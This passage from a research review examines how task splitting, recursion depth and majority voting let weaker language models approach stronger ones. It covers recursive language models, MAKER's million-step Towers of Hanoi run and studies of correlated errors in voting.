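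Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested newer models on more varied work. One model planned and the other carried out the plan, using tools over many turns. They tried all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 on five kinds of task, and also paired small and large open models.

To divide the credit between the two roles, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory. The splitter's share of an improvement is the average of two gains, one from upgrading the splitter while the answerer is weak and one from upgrading it while the answerer is strong. The answerer's share follows the same rule. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about company reports, Qwen3.5 scored 28.7% with the 4B model in both roles, 20.0% with only the planner upgraded to 27B, 60.0% with only the answerer upgraded, and 57.3% with both upgraded:

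splitter's share = ½ × (20.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 60.0) = −5.7 points

answerer's share = ½ × (60.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 20.0) = 34.3 points

The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the scores published by Liu et al. and Wu et al., along with three of Jiang's other results.

| Task | Upgrade | Splitter's share | Answerer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B | 3.3 | 23.1 |
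| MATH, hardest level (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B to 14B | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| GSM8K (Wu and colleagues) | Vicuna to GPT-3.5 | 0.9 | 35.7 |
| DROP (Wu and colleagues) | Vicuna to GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 30.3 |
| FinanceBench (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B | −5.7 | 34.3 |
| Medical records (Jiang and colleagues) | Small to large open model | 29.0 | 3.0 |
| Software repair (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B | 19.9 | −0.5 |
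| Software repair (Jiang and colleagues) | MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1 | 25.3 | 22.6 |

The model that splits the task (the planner) matters more when the hard decision is part of the plan. Each question about medical records depends on choosing the right request to send to the records system, and little work remains once the plan names that request. In software repair, the planner has to work out where in the code to make the change. Financial questions are easy to plan, but the model that answers the parts must find and read the right passages in long documents.

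Jiang and colleagues also added a third model that checked the plan before execution. On a test of tool use, GLM-5.1 as planner scored 69.9% without a checker and 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked its plans. GPT-5.4 as planner scored 80.4% without a checker and 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked its plans. A checker can therefore help a weak planner, provided the checker is the better planner.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, conclude that planning limits systems in which an orchestrator sends subtasks to helpers, the opposite of Liu and colleagues' conclusion. They tested Qwen3 models on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, with helpers that searched the web, ran code or read files. When the 8B orchestrator reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0% with 1.7B helpers, 23.0% with 8B helpers and 23.6% with 32B helpers.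 When it did not reason, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they divide the work. Żywot's orchestrator reads each reply, decides what to ask next and writes the final answer, so it does the splitting, the combining and most of the reasoning. In Liu's system, the answerer does the combining. In both studies, the model that had more of the reasoning to do had the larger effect on the score. Żywot's results are also stronger evidence for having the orchestrator reason than for making it larger. With 8B helpers and every model reasoning, an 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and a 32B orchestrator scored 21.2%.

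Using a weak model to split the task may still be better than not splitting it. In *AOrchestra* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.1% working alone and 57.0% as the helper of a much weaker orchestrator, Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised the score to 68.5%, about halfway between 57.0% and the 80.0% that Gemini 3 Flash scored in both roles.

A more capable model does not always split tasks better. *DCAS* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 to plan for a model with 30 billion parameters. That model scored 57.8% with Sonnet's plans and between 54.2% and 56.0% with Opus's. One proposed reason is that Opus's plans left out steps that the smaller model needed. The gap is small, and Sonnet may have suited the surrounding software better.

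### Good splits and weak answerers

Across these studies, the answerer matters more than the splitter when the split is supplied or easy to find, and less when finding it is the hard part. Even with a supplied split, the choice of answerer may matter little if the pieces are small enough for almost any model. *SCOPE* (2026) searches for ways to turn a written policy into a set of narrow questions. Once it had found a good set, accuracy depended much less on which model answered. The search also produced more questions for weaker answerers, with the largest increase for the smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano. A good splitter can therefore make up for a weak answerer by dividing the task more finely, if the task allows it.

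None of these studies tested combining as a separate role, since the answerer or the orchestrator always did it along with other work. The test questions had known answers, and most were familiar kinds of problem that models had probably seen people split before. The studies did not test the hardest case for HCH, a question that nobody yet knows how to divide. They also stopped after one level of splitting, apart from the program that Ought wrote by hand. Skill at splitting might matter more in a deep tree, where every level above the leaves depends on it, than in any of these pairings.

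## What happens as the recursion gets deeper?

Nearly all the systems so far split a task once, or in a fixed pattern that people chose. A person in HCH can split the task again at every node, so testing the threshold claim requires running trees of different depths on the same tasks. The main experiment of this kind is *Recursive Language Models*, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of MIT published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In their design, the model chooses where to cut a long text and when to call a model on the pieces, and the researchers set only the maximum depth.

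### How a recursive language model works

In an ordinary call, the model reads the whole prompt. Here, software stores the prompt as a variable in a running Python session. The model at the top of the tree, or root, sees only the prompt's length, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest. The root writes code to inspect the text, the session runs it, and the root sees a shortened copy of any printed output. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, so a short loop can launch hundreds of calls. The root repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. The answer can be a variable in the session, so it can be longer than anything the root could write out itself.

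In one example run, Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, received a prompt listing several hundred general-knowledge questions, each with a user's ID. Its task was to list every pair of users who each had at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept.

1. The root printed the first lines to learn the format.
2. It cut the list into batches of 100 lines and sent each batch to a fresh call, which sorted the questions into six categories.
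3. Ordinary code collected the categories for each user and found 131 users who qualified.
4. More code generated all the pairs (131 users make 8,515 of them) and stored them in a variable.

The fresh calls did the part that required understanding language, and code did the rest. The root split the task soundly but failed at the last step, choosing which result to return. Instead of returning the stored list, it kept redoing the classification with new calls and finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong.

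The root's own knowledge can also save a lot of work. In another run, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents (8.3 million tokens) and a question about a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. Its first search included "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", the town that turned out to hold the festival. A sub-call found the winner's name in the one matching article, and two more calls confirmed the answer. The run cost about eight cents. Without that knowledge, the root would have had to start with less targeted searches.

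### Scores at each depth

The researchers tested four tasks. OOLONG has questions about totals in long lists, such as whether one category of question is more common than another. OOLONG-Pairs requires a list of pairs of users, as in the example above, and is scored by F1. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents, and CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. At depth 0, the root can write code but cannot call a model. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, and at depths 2 and 3 its sub-calls can have Python sessions and sub-calls of their own.

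| Root model | Maximum depth | OOLONG-Pairs | OOLONG | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One ordinary call | 0.1 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 88.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 91.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | One ordinary call | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 17.3 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
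| Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 23.1 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 21.1 | 32.0 | 68.7 | 44.0 |

The one-call scores on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA are low partly because many inputs were too long for one call. The inputs for the two OOLONG tasks did fit, so those tasks allow a fair comparison.

GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs are the best evidence here for the threshold claim. Its score rose at every depth, and three levels of calls cost little more than one ($0.39 per question against $0.33). But more than half of the total improvement came at depth 0, from code alone. The next three levels added 14.1, 7.5 and 10.5 points, on a test of only 20 questions. The task also does not need a deep tree, because one round of labelling followed by code can solve it. The extra levels may have made the labelling more reliable without letting the system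 solve a harder kind of problem.

The other tasks show no consistent benefit from depth. GPT-5 gained 20 points on OOLONG when it could make sub-calls, but only two more from the next two levels. Qwen3-Coder did worse on OOLONG at depths 2 and 3 than in one ordinary call. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best without sub-calls, and each further level lowered its score. But on BrowseComp-Plus it gained 23 points between depth 1 and depth 2, which is about 35 of the 150 questions and too many to explain by chance.

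The researchers attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to its coding mistakes. Its runs contained many more syntax errors than GPT-5's, even when the final answer was right. A sub-call that must write its own code can make the same errors, so each extra level adds places where a run can fail. This is plausible, but the researchers counted the errors only in depth-1 runs, and the explanation does not account for the gain on BrowseComp-Plus.

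Another weakness of the comparison is that Qwen3-Coder filled every node of its own trees, while GPT-5 was only the root of its trees. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls, which the researchers found a good balance between ability and cost. GPT-5's results therefore show that a strong root can gain from several levels of a weaker model, but they don't show how a tree made entirely of GPT-5 would do.

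The prompts also differed, because the team wrote the instructions for GPT-5 and had to add a warning for Qwen3-Coder, which otherwise launched thousands of calls for basic tasks. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder sometimes made a separate call for every line of a list, while GPT-5 made about ten calls in total.

### A reproduction in which depth did harm

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tasks were OOLONG, with shorter lists than in the original, and S-NIAH, in which the model must find a single fact hidden in a long irrelevant text.

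| Setup | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary call | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Depth 1 | 85% | 90% | 42.1% | 60.0% |
| Depth 2 | 70% | 90% | 33.7% | 55.0% |

Depth 2 did worse than depth 1 in three of the four comparisons and the same in the fourth. DeepSeek's time per S-NIAH question also rose from 3.6 seconds in one call to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

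Wang ran 20 questions once for each setup, so each gap between depths 1 and 2 is only one to three questions, and chance could explain any one of them. DeepSeek's jump from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG is also misleading, because when answering in a single ordinary call, it found the answers but put them in long explanations that the scoring program rejected. Kimi's results are more informative, because it answered well in one call and lost 27 points when it had to work through code and sub-calls.

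The logs show three ways in which runs failed:

- **Losing the text.** Asked at depth 2 for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.
- **Returning code instead of an answer.** Kimi computed a count correctly formatted for Python, then gave the print command as its final answer.
- **Checking without end.** DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes on one OOLONG question, writing out its labels and tallies at length, and never gave the answer in the required form.

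A stronger model would not necessarily avoid all of these. They concern how to work inside the recursive software, which neither model had practised.

### Hints about how to split

The MIT team also tried recursion on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that are short but hard to reason through, each made of many subproblems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them in one call and 50.6% as a recursive model with a maximum depth of 1. With hints about how to decompose the problems, the recursive version reached 65.6%.

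In the hints, the researchers told the root to do no reasoning itself. It was to use a sub-call to list the subproblems and their dependencies, then solve them in order with fresh calls, check each answer before using it, and assemble the result. The researchers also gave a version of the hints to the model working in one call.

| Subject | One call | One call with hints | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
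|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0% | 37.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 30.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 28.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the recursive version gained on logic, chess and chemistry but did far worse than a single call on maths and computer science. Some of the gain on logic and chess may come from running code rather than from splitting the problem. With hints, the recursive version beat a single call without hints on every subject. So GPT-5.2 could already solve many of the pieces but often failed to organise the work. People had to supply the method, just as Zhou and colleagues' model solved almost all the school maths problems it had missed once a person split them up. Maths was the only subject where a single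 call with hints scored higher than the recursive system with hints (37.0% against 32.0%), which casts doubt on whether recursion adds anything there.

### Training a model to be the root

A small model can fail in this software for lack of one skill. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, struggled as a recursive model because it did not code well enough. The MIT researchers then trained it on runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder:

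1. Qwen3-Coder worked through 750 tasks from a separate benchmark, producing 2,250 runs.
2. The researchers discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000.
3. They corrected common slips in format, such as a final answer given in the wrong way, which affected 16% of turns.
4. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate each turn of the root.

The trained model improved by a median of 28.3% across the four test tasks and ran more than three times as fast, although the training tasks were unrelated to the tests. The researchers trained only the root's job because they thought a good sub-call needs little more than general reasoning ability. Training can therefore raise a base model's effective strength with fairly little compute (48 hours on one high-end chip) when the model is weak at managing the work rather than at doing the pieces. The demonstrations came from a model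 60 times as large, so the result doesn't show that a weak model can teach itself to split tasks.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab followed this up in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), using newer models and eight harder tasks. Their harness, the software around the model, had the same recursive design at depth 1. They compared a weaker base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a stronger one, Qwen3.8-27B.

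| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary call | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive, untrained | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive, reinforcement learning on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive, trained to imitate guided runs | Not tested | 58.5 |

Recursion lowered the weaker model's average by 7 points and raised the stronger model's by 16. Reinforcement learning on short tasks only brought the weaker model back to its one-call score. After this training, it made sub-calls in 36% of runs, down from 50%, and relied more on plain code. Rewarding a weak base model for correct answers may therefore teach it to avoid splitting tasks.

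The best result came from a model that the researchers call RLM-27B, which needed guidance from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus studied separate examples of each task, wrote a strategy for it, and built artificial tasks that the same strategy would solve. Qwen3.8-27B worked through these with the strategy as a hint, and the researchers then trained it on its successful runs. In some of the artificial tasks, ready-made answers replaced the sub-calls, so the root could practise its part with less computation. The trained model made sub-calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and finished in 6.5 turns on average instead of 18.4. This training resembles iterated amplification, with Opus in place of the human who knows how to split the question.

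Zhang and colleagues then removed the depth limit. They picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and untrained Qwen3.8-27B 57.7% of the time, and joined them into random chains of four. A model had two attempts at each task and had to solve it to receive the next. By default, both models worked through all four tasks in one growing context. Each call could instead solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole recursive system. The table gives the share of chains each model completed.

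| Model | Default | With a hint to recurse | Trained to recurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

If RLM-27B succeeded at each task independently at its usual rate, it would complete about 90% of the chains. It completed 55% when working in one context. Training it to recurse closed most of that gap, while telling it to recurse without the training lowered its score. The same training halved the untrained model's score, to 9.9%. At a 57.7% success rate per task, that model would complete four tasks in a row about 11% of the time, so its own error rate explains most of its failures with fresh contexts. The 90% and 11% estimates are both rough because of the second attempts. Depth helped when each node was already reliable at its own task and had practised delegating the rest.

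### What depth buys in principle

A mathematical result supports depth much more strongly, but under idealised conditions. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model with two extra commands. "Call" opens a fresh context for a subproblem, and "return" sends back the answer and discards the working. Each context can hold S tokens, which must be enough for the original input. They prove that, with no limit on depth, this system can solve any problem a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S.

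The proof has the model simulate a simple computer. Suppose a call must determine what the computer's memory contains at one position after step 1,000. It can make fresh calls about step 999, which make calls about step 998, and so on back to the start. Each call needs only the input, a step number and a position, not the history of earlier steps. Forty binary digits are enough to label a trillion steps, whereas a single chain of thought that wrote down every step would need a context trillions of tokens long.

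The recursion depth must be allowed to grow with the problem. The table shows what each arrangement can solve when the context grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One continuous chain of thought | Those that take a polynomial number of steps (the class P) |
| A fixed depth of recursion, or one context with repeated summarising | Those that take a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE) |
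| Unlimited depth | Those that take an exponential number of steps (EXPTIME) |

Computer scientists widely believe that each class is larger than the one above it. Recursion to a fixed depth is in principle no more powerful than one model that keeps summarising its own notes. Yang and colleagues place the MIT design among these shallow schemes, so on this account its gains at depths 1 to 3 come from practical advantages, such as giving each call less text to read.

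The theorem depends on a base model that never makes a mistake, a Transformer of fixed size whose weights are chosen in the proof so that it carries out each step exactly. The proof does not show that training would find such weights, or that the model could work out a decomposition for itself. The theorem is a precise version of Ought's observation that a tree of very limited workers can run any program if somebody supplies the program. The amount of computation may also be enormous, because the depth can grow exponentially and the system repeats work on identical questions unless it stores the answers.

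When the base is a real language model, errors compound from call to call, so at such depths even a very low per-step error rate can ruin the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a chain of thought of the same length faces the same risk, and that discarding each call's intermediate reasoning keeps a mistake there from confusing other calls. But a wrong answer still passes to the parent call unless something catches it, such as voting among repeated calls.

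The researchers also trained models to recurse. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve logic puzzles by fixing one variable at a time and asking a copy of itself whether the puzzle could still be solved. On 100 puzzles at each level, it scored 98% on easy, 95% on medium and 64% on hard. The hard puzzles were larger than any in its training. Much bigger models, given only a prompt, scored at most 53% on the hard puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison favours the trained model, because the researchers had taught it a known search procedure.

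Their test on the board game Go was fairer because they trained the same small network on the same search records in two formats, one long chain of thought and separate contexts with calls and returns. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive version reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for chain of thought. On positions like those in training, no recursive context exceeded 54 tokens, while the longest chain of thought was 16,356 tokens.

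### Problems longer than the training examples

The Go result suggests that isolation affects what a model learns as well as how much it has to read. In September 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using small Transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and kept only the last digit of each result. One network saw the complete record of the calculation at every step, while the other saw only its current subproblem. When the second network evaluated square(4), for example, it returned 6 without seeing how that result would be used.

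On expressions like those in training, the two did equally well once they had enough examples. The researchers prove that this should happen in theory, because a network that sees everything can learn to ignore the irrelevant parts with little extra training. On longer calculations, the two performed differently.

| Length of the calculation, relative to the training limit | Sees only the subproblem | Sees the whole record |
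|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the full limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The network that saw the whole record also did steadily worse as the calls went deeper than they had in training, while the other network stayed accurate.

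The researchers attribute the difference to shortcuts. In one test, they arranged the training examples so that a value returned deep in the calculation always equalled the final answer. The network with the full context could copy that value. When the researchers broke the link, that network scored 7.0% and gave the copied value 92.7% of the time. The network with isolated contexts did not have access to the value and scored 87.3%. Isolation hurt performance when Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to answer questions, because their subquestions left out context needed for the answer. In the researchers' own tests, each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it.

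Consistent with these results, Yang and colleagues prove that if a model with isolated contexts handles a subproblem correctly in training, it will handle the same subproblem correctly inside any larger problem, at any depth. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of subproblems. Accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with full-sized language models. They trained the root on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The recursive system's score on the long versions closely followed its score on the short ones. A model that read everything in one context improved in training, but much less on the long versions. The learned strategies also carried over to new subject matter when the task had the same structure, for example from ranking essays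 by writing style to ranking maths problems. They carried over much less to the eight harder tasks, which were structured differently. On those, the same kind of training raised the stronger model's average by only 2.4 points.

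## Can many calls to a weak model replace a strong one?

A base model that gets each step right with probability p gets s steps in a row right with probability p^s, if its errors are independent and nothing catches them. At 99% per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A stronger model gets further before it fails, but its chance of success also falls with each added step. A weak model can replace the stronger one on long tasks only if extra calls remove errors faster than extra steps add them.

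The 37% figure assumes independent errors. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that without independence, a chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, can succeed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. It succeeds 99% of the time if all the errors fall in the same 1% of attempts, and never if every attempt contains exactly one error.

### The voting threshold

The usual remedy for a weak model's errors is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. One efficient rule is to keep calling the model on a step until one answer has appeared k more times than any other.

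To find the chance that the right answer wins, assume that there is only one possible wrong answer, which the model gives with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote, so that the wrong answer wins. The probability of the swapped sequence is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same for every sequence. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k, which gives:

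chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model is right 90% of the time and voting stops when one answer leads by two votes, the right answer wins in 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8% of cases. Requiring a lead of three raises this to 99.9%. For a model with accuracy p, each call moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a step that requires a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) calls.

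The table applies this to a task of 1,048,575 steps. For a 95% chance of finishing without an error, each step can fail only about once in 20 million attempts.

| Chance that one call is right | Lead needed | Calls per step | Calls for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 51% | 421 | 21,000 | 22 billion |
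| 50% or less | No lead is enough | | |

The lead needed grows slowly with the length of the task. If each call is right 90% of the time, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of 11 instead of 8. The accuracy of the base model matters much more, and there is a sharp threshold at 50%. If each call is right 40% of the time, more calls make the result worse. The right answer wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% with a lead of three and 2% with a lead of ten.

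This is a threshold in base strength, as the threshold claim requires, but it applies to a single small step. If the base usually gets a step right, voting lets it do so almost every time, so it can repeat the step millions of times. Voting does not help with steps the base usually gets wrong.

When there are many possible wrong answers, voting can help even if a single call is right less than 50% of the time, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. Ferreira (2026, *Cognitive Cells*) measured this on arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, set to give very varied answers. A single call was right 47% of the time, but the vote was right 63% of the time because the wrong answers differed from one another.

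Voting also works best on very small steps. If each call had to do 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each, only about one response in 23,000 would be completely right, and voting would need several of those. Under the same assumptions, the whole task would cost about 17,000 times as much as with one step per call.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this voting rule to run a real task of that length. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely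 with more.

MAKER makes each move in four stages:

1. The software gives a fresh call the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The call returns the next move and the position after it.
3. At least three calls do this in parallel. The software discards suspect responses and asks again.
4. When one answer leads by three votes, the software passes the new position to the next step.

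To choose a base model, the team measured the error rates and costs of several models on a sample of steps, then used the voting formula to project what each would cost for the whole puzzle. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, had the lowest projected total. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable. A weaker model can cost less overall because, as the table above shows, a base that is right 99% of the time errs ten times as often as one that is right 99.9% of the time but needs only about a third more calls.

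The software discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 1 in 1,000 responses of ordinary length were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, gpt-4.1-mini treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached its output limit.

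Such responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered because the errors clustered on particular steps. If all steps were equally hard and errors independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. When the software repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them, both were wrong on many more.

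MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, but one step needed 18 votes. On that step, disk 14 was at the bottom of a peg and disk 2 at the top. In some responses, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one, and put disk 13 on it. These responses all gave the same wrong move but recorded the new position in two different ways, so the software counted them as two different answers. Splitting the wrong votes this way probably helped the right answer win.

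### What MAKER was given

The result shows that a weak model can get further through a long task than much stronger ones, but the researchers had already done the hardest part. Their prompt contained a complete strategy in two rules. The model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move disk 1, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. The researchers also chose the step size, one move per call. gpt-4.1-mini only had to apply a rule and copy out three lists, which it already did correctly more than 99% of the time.

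Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they test only execution. They acknowledge that a short program solves the puzzle, and they leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be divided into steps this small. MAKER is therefore close to Ought's very limited workers, who need somebody to give them the program.

A smaller experiment was much closer to HCH, because the model did the splitting, answering and combining itself. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers using gpt-4.1-mini. Some calls proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The process repeated on each part, and further votes chose among the answers and the combinations. As the number of votes needed to win rose, accuracy reached 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers.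 But multiplication has a standard method that was surely in the model's training data, so the experiment did not test whether voting can find a split for an unfamiliar problem.

### Steps that the model gets wrong every time

Average accuracy per step does not show whether voting will work, because the whole chain fails if the model prefers a wrong answer at even one step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a much shorter puzzle. In it, n red pieces and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and they must swap places by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained a winning strategy, and each call made one move. The voting used MAKER's rule with a lead of three, but did not discard suspect responses.

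| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle 96% of the time but never solved the 255-move one, which has 15 pieces per side, so length can't explain the failure. Its error rate was close to zero on most moves, but in the 255-move puzzle it got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and voting then selected the wrong answer. The mistakes were trivial. When a long block of same-coloured pieces changed, the models often copied it with one piece too many or too few.

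LEAD addresses this by isolating the calls less. If the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and LEAD takes a vote among the predictions for the disputed move. On its hardest move with 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from the position just before that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. With 13 pieces per side, the extra predictions raised o4-mini's token use from 1.5 million per puzzle with voting to about 7 million with LEAD.

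The hard moves also differed from model to model, because the difficulty came from each model's tendencies rather than from the puzzle. A vote among different models might therefore avoid some of the errors on these moves. The fewer errors the models share, the more a vote would help.

### How many independent votes a team has

On ordinary questions, shared errors limit voting much sooner than they did in MAKER. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 copies. The copies answered independently, and the most common answer won. The table shows averages over the models. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, MMLU-Hard is a set of difficult knowledge questions, and ARC-Challenge tests school science.

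| Benchmark | One call | At least one of 30 calls right | Gain from voting, 2 to 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 point |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

The right answer was often among the 30, but voting almost never selected it, because the same questions are hard for every copy of a model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 10% of the time on another 40, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. One call per question gets 58 of the 100 right on average. Voting over 30 calls gets about 60 right, because it succeeds on nearly all the easy questions and fails on nearly all the hard ones. Yet at least one of the 30 calls is right on about 98 questions. Voting converges on the model's most common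 answer to each question, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could predict their voting results from this to within half a point on average.

A standard formula converts the correlation between errors, written ρ, into the number of independent votes that a team of N is worth:

independent votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0, 30 calls count as 30 independent votes. In the example above, ρ is 0.63, so 30 calls count as 1.6 votes, and more calls can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.6. The 13 models had correlations between 0.64 and 0.93, so 30 calls counted as between 1.1 and 1.5 votes.

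These scores understate what voting can do, because the prompts asked for an answer before any explanation. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and voting across 30 calls raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Written reasoning gives the calls more ways to differ. Greater randomness does not reliably improve the vote. Raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B, which makes its outputs more varied, made it more likely that at least one call was right but did not change the accuracy of the vote.

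Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own had a larger effect, but the number of copies made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the gain was 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 with 29. Much of the gain probably came from letting the copies reason, since they had to give their first answers without reasoning.

gpt-oss-20b averaged 84.7% across the five benchmarks with a single call. None of the other 12 models reached that score with 30 copies and three rounds of answers. The closest, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, got 83.0%. Phi-4, also a 14-billion-parameter model, went from 48.4% alone to 68.2%. Many calls narrowed but didn't close the gap between weak and strong models, and most of the improvement came from revision.

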